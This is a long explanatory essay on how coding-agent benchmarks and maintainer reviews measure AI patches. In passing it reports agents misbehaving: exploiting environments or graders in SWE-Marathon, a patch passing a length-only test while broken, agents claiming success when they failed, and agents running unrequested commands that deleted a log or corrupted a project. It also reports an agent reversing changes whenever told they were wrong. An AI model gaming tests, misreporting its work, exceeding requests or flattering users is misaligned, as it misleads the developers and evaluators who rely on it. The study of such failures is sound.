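The highest figure comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write plausible but wrong patches and then tests to catch them. The first version of these tests was too strict for 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers had to correct it by hand. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they did not convert a database password to text, which matters only if the password supplied is not already text.

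Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, were more careful about what counts as an error. One AI agent reads the task and the patch, and writes tests for requirements that the patch may have missed. The reference patch must pass each test, and a second agent discards any test for behaviour that the task did not ask for. On SWE-bench Verified, the added tests lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 80.5% to 74.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks but evidently no better tests, the researchers rejected 29.2% of the patches that the benchmark had accepted, and the model's score fell from 51.4% to 36.4%.

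Tests that are too strict lower scores and tests that are too weak raise them. These errors could roughly cancel out in an average score and still leave the ranking of agents wrong. A model that remembers a fix can pass a strict test that an equally capable model fails, and an agent that does only the minimum gains most from a weak test. When *SWE-ABS* applied its tests to the 30 leading agents, the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

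### Newer issues and original tasks

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench address contamination by regularly adding recent issues, so that researchers can test a model on fixes that people wrote after its release. Chen and colleagues took the 110 tasks in their check from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 17.27% of them, compared with 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is probably not the whole reason for the gap. The model still resolved 35.6% of the older tasks with the projects disguised, so the newer ones may be harder.

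Refreshed benchmarks need newer issues for each new model, so scores from different months may not refer to the same tasks. Chen and colleagues also consider these benchmarks too limited in size and in types of issue to represent real work fully. New issues still come with tests written for one particular fix. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues built a set of issues newer than the models' training data and found that weak tests remained a problem.

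After the second audit, OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, already took this approach. It has 113 tasks in 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so agents have no public fix to remember or copy. Datacurve also wrote the grading programs by hand, to check what the software does rather than how an agent implemented it. Agents work without internet access, and each configuration attempts the whole set four times.

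When DeepSWE launched in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The leading models had been much closer together on SWE-bench Pro. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, which has results for 68 systems, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

The choice of benchmark affected rankings. In Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, this agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and one point behind Claude Code with Fable 5.

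Using original tasks helps more with the problem of public fixes than with the problem of weak tests. Yao and colleagues examined 2,848 attempts at DeepSWE tasks that had passed the tests and rejected 43.5% of them, which lowered the models' combined score from 45.7% to 25.8%. In one attempt, a model had to make a compressed file smaller than an earlier version. It cut the data off one byte short of the earlier file's length, so the result was no longer a valid compressed file, but the attempt passed because the test compared only the lengths.

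These rejections depend on the judgement of AI agents, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable attempts is not always clear. A cheaper version of the method reused tests from one attempt to grade others. Only about half of the resulting rejections matched the full review, mainly because some task descriptions were vague about requirements.

The same problem affects benchmarks with even longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 tasks on which agents processed an average of 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and in 13.8% of attempts an agent tried to exploit the environment or the grading program. The benchmark's developers had reviewed their tests with such exploits in mind, but Yao and colleagues still rejected 15 of the 28 successful attempts they examined from two of the tasks.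 Longer tasks have more requirements that agents can miss and test writers can overlook.

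## Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

Better tests can catch more wrong behaviour, but a maintainer may still reject a patch that passes them because it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later. Some researchers therefore grade patches by whether they are mergeable, meaning that a maintainer would accept them as they stand. This is closer than a test result to the standard that real projects apply, but it varies between projects. A library with hundreds of contributors needs documentation and a consistent style far more than a script with one author does.

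### An early comparison on 18 issues

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two standards on a small scale. METR wanted to understand why developers in its own experiment had worked more slowly with AI, although agents did well on benchmarks. It took 18 issues from two of the projects in that experiment, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests.

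About 38% of the attempts passed the tests from the human fix, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's researchers read one attempt for each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. They looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
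| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four attempts passed, which is a very small sample, but apart from wrong core functions, problems were about as common in them as in the failed attempts. The researchers estimated that the passing attempts would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the average time the maintainers had spent. A patch that nobody would merge may therefore still save work, though the estimates were rough and the researchers did not maintain the projects.

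### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, this time on SWE-bench Verified and with actual maintainers. It recruited four by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running tests. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and agents score about the same on them as on the whole set. The tasks are much smaller than those in the 2025 study, with human fixes changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

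The patches came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, of which 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. The researchers mixed 47 reference patches in with these.

Each patch went into a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how far along the patch was towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This blinding was imperfect, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer may remember a fix that the project merged.

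Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, which could have made them stricter or more lenient. METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

### Why a raw 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 reference patches (68%), although all of them were already part of their project. Reviewers judged about half of the rejected patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Reviewers evidently disagree about the final details, and a reviewer today may reject what another accepted years ago.

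A model that wrote patches exactly as good as the merged human ones would therefore score about 68% in this review. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by the human one:

```
adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68
example:              0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50
```

Test scores need no such adjustment, because all the reference patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages themselves. If T is the average test score and M the average raw merge rate, both in percent:

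```
T − M        = 34.9
T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

M ≈ 23,   M / 0.68 ≈ 33,   T ≈ 58
```

For every 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58. Maintainers would have merged about 23 of those patches, or 33 with the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, a little over 40% of the passing patches were not good enough, which METR summarizes as "roughly half".

The adjustment is approximate because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and the study's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55% and about 30 at 81%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. METR also warns against reading the result as a comparison of AI and people, because the human patches had been through review before the projects merged them, while the agents' patches were first drafts.

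### Reasons for rejection

A maintainer could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor. The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do what the issue asked.
- Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On many tasks, though, it went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
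- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly by writing better code.
- GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was much worse.

A buyer who looked only at test scores would have seen little difference between the last three. Some patches did not fix the issue, which is the same problem Wang and colleagues found by writing new tests. Better tests could in principle catch these patches, but someone has to read the code to find problems with its quality.

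To check whether maintainers were rejecting patches over minor problems, METR also counted a patch as a success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Success rates were still 23.8 points below the test scores before any adjustment, so many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes.

The study also expresses the gap as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The researchers fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the benchmark's estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer.

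| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual figures are unreliable. The benchmark's shortest time band is "under 15 minutes", so a horizon of two or eight minutes comes from extending the curve beyond the data. It is safer to conclude only that the horizon is several times longer when measured by the tests than when measured by the maintainers' decisions.

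### First drafts without automated checks

Pull requests normally come with the results of automated checks, like the 42 that the pandas fix passed. The researchers could not run these checks on old versions of the projects, so the maintainers had to judge the patches by reading them, knowing only that they had passed a set of tests. Maintainers may have rejected patches they were unsure about or missed faults that a check would have caught. The human patches were reviewed under the same conditions, so the adjustment should remove much of the effect.

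In other ways the review favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which would often have been a reason to send a patch back, and the researchers deleted stray debugging files before the review.

The lack of revision matters more, because any request for changes, however small, counted as a rejection. Under that rule the pandas correlation fix would have failed in its first round, when the maintainer asked for a release notes entry. An agent could probably have fixed many of the style problems if someone had passed on the complaints or if its instructions had described the project's standards. METR accepts this and does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Its merge rates describe first drafts from agents that worked alone. A different study would have to measure how many rounds of correction such drafts need and how much of a maintainer's time they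 take.

The models tested are also old by now, and include none of those that score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified. All the patches came from one harness, in which models tended to score lower than the companies reported.

### Valid patches that fail the tests

For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This assumption makes the merge rate too low if good patches often fail. METR checked it using the 31 failed patches in the review, which covered 27 issues. A maintainer would accept a failed patch for only one of these issues (3.7%), and correcting for that rate barely changed the results.

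This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit a month earlier, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations chose their samples. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. The 31 failed patches were the ones that maintainers had happened to review in a pilot and a later check.

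The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests or description were faulty, while the maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good. A test that requires a function name missing from the description can still give the correct result by failing a patch that doesn't work, and patches from the weaker models of 2024 often didn't work.

OpenAI's count of flawed tasks amounts to at least 16% of all 500 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of them were flawed. One issue in 27 does not rule out either figure, since a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

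Even the higher figure would not close the gap. The adjusted gap would shrink by about 9 points, to 15, if 16% of the tasks had bad tests, the agents failed every one of those tasks for that reason alone, and maintainers would have merged those patches as often as the patches that passed.

### Whether the gap is growing

Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the evidence for this trend is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which left out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. If test scores did keep rising faster than merge rates, benchmarks would become steadily more misleading.

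Test scores were higher than merge rates in all three projects, by 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. The gap grew by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed in scikit-learn, where the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the data: a gentle upward line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change. Each description was fitted to all but one of the language models and then used to predict the one left out, and this was repeated for every model. The mean squared error, where lower is better, was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change.

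The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust the upward line, but it is not evidence that progress stopped. The typical errors, found by taking square roots, are about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, which are nearly the same. With only five models, a flat line can easily have a lower error than a sloped one even when there is a real upward trend, because a slope estimated from four points is so unreliable. The order of the models also affects the result. GPT-5, which has poor code quality, comes late in the series, and the series mixes Anthropic's larger Opus model with its cheaper Sonnet models.

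Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, drew nearly the opposite lesson. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his point that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, a model would close the roughly sevenfold gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's two time horizons in 8 to 17 months. This assumes that code quality, as maintainers judge it, improves as fast as performance on tests, and five models are too few to establish that.

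### FrontierCode's recorded judgement

Maintainers cannot review hundreds of patches every time a company releases a model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, to record maintainers' judgement once and apply it automatically. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. It therefore has some of the guidance that the agents in METR's review lacked.

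The grading combines several methods. Hidden tests check what the code does, and the project's own tools check that it builds and meets the formatting rules. The grading program also runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail, much as Django's reviewers do by hand. Other checks limit which files the patch may touch and how large it may be. A language model adapts the tests when a correct patch might fail because it uses a different function name. This addresses the flaw OpenAI found in the Pylint task. A language model also grades the patch's quality against written criteria.

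The maintainer who wrote the task marks each criterion as either a blocker, where failure would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

In one task, the agent has to create a helper called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line would go to the new destination. A maintainer might well object, but in a live review the agent could fix the problem in a minute. FrontierCode gives the patch a zero with no chance to revise it, so, like METR's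 study, it measures first drafts.

Lu and colleagues had task authors test their own grading criteria, first with a lazy solution that should fail and then with an unusual one that should pass. They report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of wrongly accepted patches and in another as a reduction in both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches.

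Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, is a harder version of the benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. The tasks come from 55% more projects, have 43% more blockers, and now include security and performance work. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

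| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

These models were 11 points apart on the older version and are 28 points apart on the new one. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new high of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

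The share of patches that would count as mergeable is probably higher than the 49.1% score, because few patches that clear every blocker also meet all the other criteria. The score is therefore not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

FrontierCode's standard may, however, be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding cases that the original pull requests didn't handle. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of merged human patches, and some of the original pull requests behind FrontierCode might be rejected too. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no acceptance rate for human patches, so its scores can't be adjusted against a human baseline.

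Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used version 1.1 to advertise the company's own model, putting SWE-2 within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Seven weeks later, Cognition published results in which SWE-2 came third among the eight models in the table on the old version and sixth on the new one, which suggests that it was not only trying to promote its product. The drop does not suggest that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, because SWE-2 leads Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build it, by about six points on both versions.

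Cognition also depends on the models it ranks. Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, praises Claude Fable 5 as a model for Devin in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), and Anthropic's models lead the benchmark. This overlap may only mean that Cognition chose the models that do best by its own standards.

*AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports that Artificial Analysis tests agents itself on 132 FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, with three attempts at each. Any attempt that looked up prohibited solution material scores zero. Independent runs like these can show whether Cognition reported the scores correctly. They are less useful for judging whether the criteria reflect what maintainers would insist on. Few outsiders can check that, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

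## Microsoft's observation of 19 developers working on open issues

METR's review and FrontierCode grade first drafts from agents that worked alone. In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft instead watched 19 developers work on 33 open issues with a coding agent and correct it as they went. They wanted to know how developers share the work with an agent, what gets in the way, and what is associated with success. A few numbers changed in *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, the version they presented at a conference later that year, and one of the changes affects the conclusions.

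### An hour with an open issue

All 19 developers worked for Microsoft and had recently contributed to one of the open-source projects that the company manages on GitHub. The researchers chose active projects with more than 50 source files and over 500 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), which excluded tutorials and abandoned code. They approached 43 contributors, of whom 26 declined or did not reply, and found two more participants through recommendations. Fourteen of the 19 had at least six years of professional experience. Only three had used Cursor before, the code editor whose built-in agent the study tested. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

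Each session was a video call of about an hour. A researcher first demonstrated Cursor on a small ball-sorting game. The developer then took remote control of the researcher's computer, where the project was already installed, and picked an issue. Five developers arrived with a task in mind, and some of those tasks were not in the project's tracker. When there was time for another issue, the researchers encouraged variety, such as a feature request or something harder after an easy bug fix.

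The researchers asked the developers to think aloud and to focus on solving the issue rather than on evaluating the agent. They also told the developers to use the AI for everything and make only small changes by hand, because some people in the pilot sessions had started editing by hand and never gone back to the agent. The study therefore can't show how often developers would give up on an agent in ordinary work, but Kumar and colleagues expect that they would do so more often than in the study.

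### From recordings to counts

The developers sent the agent 269 prompts, about eight per issue. The researchers labelled the recordings with categories from two fixed lists. One list covers what the developer did, such as following the agent live, checking a proposed change, editing the agent's code or stopping the agent early. The other covers what information each prompt contained, what kind of response it asked for and what the agent then did.

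In the second list, the distinction between contextual and expert knowledge mattered for success. Contextual knowledge is what anyone could get from the issue or from running the code, as in the prompt "There are build errors in your solution". A prompt such as "Usually we don't set an upperbound. I think 3.10 should be fine now" gives the agent expert knowledge, which comes from the developer's experience with the project.

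To check the labels, a second researcher relabelled the segments of a session without seeing the first researcher's labels. Their agreement was 0.92 for actions and 0.89 for conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both values are high, but each comes from only one session. The researchers did not analyse how long each activity took, because thinking aloud slows people down.

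The developers asked for code changes in half of their prompts and asked about the existing code in 27%. They asked the agent to run tests in 16% and to explain its own changes in 11%. (Some prompts contained more than one of these requests.) In 52% of the prompts requesting code, they asked the agent to correct something it had already written, a kind of request that SWE-bench doesn't include.

The developers supervised the agent closely. They followed its steps live for 84% of their prompts and read the changed lines after 67% of the responses that contained code. They tested or debugged by hand on 21 of the 33 issues. They wrote code by hand on only 14 issues, and on 10 of those they just edited the agent's code.

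### Sixteen successes

An issue counted as a success if the developer was satisfied enough with the patch to submit it under their own name.

| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| Developer ready to submit the patch | 10 |
| Developer satisfied, but some setup or testing left for later | 6 |
| Progress, but no finished fix | 10 |
| No progress | 2 |
| Fix abandoned for lack of progress | 1 |
| Issue dropped for outside reasons | 4 |

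Kumar and colleagues leave out the last four, so their success rate is 16 out of 29, or 55%. With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 38% to 72% (Wilson method). The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats the issues as independent, but some developers worked on several.

The rate would be 48% if the four dropped issues were counted as failures. One reason for dropping an issue was that the developer doubted it was valid. Recognising an invalid issue is a good outcome in real work because it avoids a useless patch, but neither percentage counts it as a success, and neither does SWE-bench.

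Nobody had to submit or merge a patch. The researchers emailed each developer the patch afterwards and did not report what became of it. Some of the 16 would probably have needed further work, given that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. The developers may also have judged the results generously, because Microsoft actively promotes AI products, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and a colleague was watching. On the other hand, success was harder because most of the developers were new to the tool and the remote connection added delays. Some of the 10 unfinished issues might have needed only another hour.

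A developer's satisfaction with a patch is also only as reliable as their understanding of it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) gave ten experienced developers an unfamiliar codebase and an agent, ran tests on the results, and then asked the developers to explain their solutions. For eight of the ten, the test results and the explanations agreed. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The Microsoft developers knew their projects, so they were less likely to have a working patch they could not explain, but nobody checked whether they understood their patches.

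### What went with success

Kumar and colleagues compared the issues that succeeded with those that failed, but they did no significance tests and caution against generalising from such a small sample.

| Comparison | Success rate in the first group | Success rate in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in steps / handed over the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge / did not | 14 of 22 (64%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
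| Wrote some code by hand / did not | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Asked for corrections / did not | 68% | 30% |
| Tested or debugged by hand / did not | 10 of 19 (53%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Other issues / ordinary bugs | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

**Delegation.** In the one-shot strategy, the developer gives the agent the whole issue description and asks for a fix. In incremental resolution, the developer divides the issue into steps, asks for one at a time and checks each before going on. Developers using the one-shot strategy still sent 7 prompts per issue on average, compared with 11 for those who worked in steps, because they followed up when the first answer was incomplete. Kumar and colleagues give only percentages for this comparison, but counts such as 10 of 12 and 5 of 13 would fit them.

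Differences in issue difficulty probably don't explain this gap. One developer, who had used Cursor before, trusted the agent with self-contained issues but guided it through those that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, developers used the one-shot strategy on easier issues and it still did worse.

The developers' knowledge is a more likely explanation. Developers need a fair idea of the solution to divide an issue into steps, and those who have one might succeed with either strategy. The developers who worked in steps also read existing code on 15 of their 18 issues, compared with 9 of 15 for the rest. Two of the 19 worked on tasks from outside the tracker, so they had no issue description to give the agent. If the researchers counted these tasks as incremental, the incremental group included some work that the developer had planned in advance.

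Developers with more than 10 recent commits (recorded changes to the project's code) supplied expert knowledge in 70% of their requests for code changes, compared with 48% for the others, so supplying it is partly a sign of knowing the project well. In the published version's regression, recent commits, professional experience, role, age and gender did not significantly predict success. But with about 30 issues and five predictors, the regression could have detected only a very strong effect.

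Causation could also run the other way. Developers gave expert knowledge more often when correcting a change (65% of such prompts) than when first asking for one (49%), so an issue that was going well enough to be worth correcting gave them more opportunities to supply it. Chance could also explain the result. If expert knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

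**Code written by hand.** Reverse causation is a clearer problem here than in the other comparisons. The researchers had asked for only small manual changes, which people make when a patch is nearly right and not when it is hopeless. The developer may also have contributed more to these successes than the agent did, since a developer who finishes a patch by hand has solved the part that the agent could not.

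In the published version, the figures for this comparison are instead 73% and 36%, which fit 11 of 15 and 5 of 14. One failed issue seems to have moved from one group to the other. By the same test as above, this change raises the probability of a gap this large by chance from about 2.5% to 6.6%, above the usual 5% threshold.

**Type of issue.** The developers resolved all five bugs that concerned only the user interface, two of three renaming or reorganisation tasks, four of eight feature requests and five of 13 other bugs. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agent was little help in finding the cause of a bug. This is plausible, since developers can check a visual fix by looking at the screen but have to trace other bugs through the code before fixing them.

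The interface bugs may have been easier, though, and the study has no measure of difficulty because it lacks reference patches. The researchers also tended to suggest harder issues after easy ones, which further complicates the comparison.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that developers should take an active part at every stage. However, developers who tested and debugged by hand succeeded slightly less often, which does not fit this advice well. Reverse causation may also explain this result, because people debug when something has gone wrong. It could hide a benefit of debugging by hand, but it could also make writing code by hand look beneficial when it is not. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns the strategies at random. METR's timing experiments randomise whether developers may use AI, but not how they delegate.

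### Where the collaboration broke down

The recordings are better evidence of how the work went wrong than of how often it did. Kumar and colleagues described only problems that several developers had, so the problems they list are unlikely to come from a single unusual session.

The agent lacked tacit knowledge. In one session, it started the project's tests, and the developer knew from experience that their long running time meant they were failing. Rather than stop the agent and tell it, the developer worked on the issue by hand while the agent reached the same conclusion. The developer could have explained this in one sentence, but would have had little reason to mention it before the tests started. Another problem the researchers describe is easier to fix. An agent's explanation of the code seemed to contradict a maintainer's comments on the issue, which made the developer doubt the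 agent. Those comments were already in writing, so a harness could have given them to the model.

The agent edited code after 38% of the prompts that did not request any edits. Sometimes this was welcome, and one developer said that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do". Unrequested terminal commands caused more trouble, because Cursor can undo an edit but not necessarily the effects of a command. One developer was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests unprompted, which deleted the log. In a benchmark run, the same mistake would usually not matter, since nobody is reading the log and only the final patch counts.

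The agent was overconfident. It presented one fix as the solution, but the developer remarked, "it works, but it's not really what I want". A test could easily miss this problem because it concerns the developer's intentions as much as the code. Anthropic observed a related problem when it ran an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. The model could not see the hidden tests and often concluded that it had succeeded when it had failed. On a benchmark, this means one failed task, but a developer also has to spend time finding out that the agent was wrong.

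The agent also agreed with developers too readily. One developer found that calling a change wrong was enough to make the agent undo it, and commented, "That makes me lose confidence in it". If an agent accepts every objection, its agreement is not evidence that the objection was right. Another developer avoided this by asking questions, such as whether a change might have negative consequences, instead of giving instructions. That developer solved the issue and learned of unnecessary type checks elsewhere in the code. This is only one case, but the technique takes little effort to try.

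Debugging was a weak point. In the worst episode, the agent ran a long series of terminal commands that corrupted the project's environment, and the developer had to abandon the issue. The same developer was puzzled that an agent so good at writing code was "bad at dealing with basic environmental commands". Another developer thought the main work had been finding where to put the code, and that doing it by hand might have been slightly faster. SWE-bench avoids much of the difficulty with environments because its builders set up a working one for every task.

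Some smaller problems came from developers and the agent working at the same time. When one developer edited the code alongside the agent, the agent duplicated part of the fix. Others stopped typing while it was running to keep its changes separate from their own. Long answers were also a nuisance. One developer overlooked a documentation link in the agent's reply and searched the web for the same page.

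### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably the version in Cursor at the time, resolved 49% of SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's own test, working alone with a short prompt and two tools. The HAL leaderboard, which a team at Princeton University runs, lists the same version at 38%. Much of this difference probably comes from the harness. Epoch AI's scores also improved significantly when it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

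It would be easy to subtract Anthropic's 49% from the developers' 55% and conclude that a developer's help is worth six points. With the Princeton score, it would be worth 17. One could also compare the one-shot strategy's 38% with the 49% and conclude that agents do 11 points worse on real work. None of these differences measures what it appears to, because the two studies differ in almost every respect:

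| | SWE-bench Verified | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 500 fixed issues | 33 open issues |
| Projects | 12 Python projects | Microsoft-managed projects in several languages |
| Selection | Screened for clear descriptions and fair tests | Chosen by the developers, partly with the researchers |
| Who did the work | An agent alone | A developer and an agent |
| Time | As long as the harness allowed | About an hour per session |
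| Standard of success | Hidden tests pass | Developer satisfied with the patch |

The first three differences could make the open issues harder or easier than the benchmark's. Nobody screened the open issues' descriptions, which could make them harder, but the developers looked for issues they could finish within an hour by editing code, which could make them easier. Success is also judged differently, since the benchmark's hidden tests reject some patches that a developer would submit and accept some that a developer would not.

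Even if the 55% figure were exact, it would not show what the agent contributed, because nobody tried the same issues without it. The agent helped a great deal if the developers would have fixed only 10 of the 29 issues on their own in the same time, but hindered them if they would have fixed 20. The study is equally compatible with both possibilities. Measuring the gap between benchmark and real work would require an agent alone, a developer alone and the two together to attempt the same issues, with the results judged by the same standard.

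### How well the findings have lasted

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and Claude Opus 5 resolves about twice as much of SWE-bench Verified. Kumar and colleagues expected such progress and argued that their findings would probably still be relevant, because the people who use models change much more slowly than the models do.

Their own data cast some doubt on the second half of that argument. The three developers who already knew Cursor supplied expert knowledge in 81% of their requests for code changes, a much higher rate than even developers who knew their projects well. They also read the agent's explanations about half as often as the others. Three people are a very small sample, but developers very likely change their habits with practice.

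*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) provides a first check with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. (To "vibe code" is to accept an agent's work without careful review.) Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All 13 kept control of the design, the implementation or both, and nine reviewed every change. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical developer gave the agent about two steps per prompt, so incremental work was still normal.

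The frictions also persisted. Eight of the 13 said that agents might do more than they asked, for example by creating extra files or rewriting whole sections. In the survey, 15 respondents considered agents unsuitable for business logic or work that requires domain knowledge, and only two considered them suitable. Respondents were more favourable about debugging than Microsoft's developers had been, with 12 considering agents suitable for it and eight unsuitable, though simple bugs were a separate category and got better ratings.

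Huang and colleagues recruited survey respondents from people active around AI projects on GitHub, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. This makes the respondents' caution more convincing, since less enthusiastic developers are unlikely to trust agents more. But the observed developers did not have to finish their tasks, and the researchers did not compare success rates between strategies. The study therefore supports the claim that professionals still work in steps, but it does not show that working this way helps them. One respondent said that tasks had to be "pretty small" a few months earlier, but that newer models were surprisingly good at larger ones.

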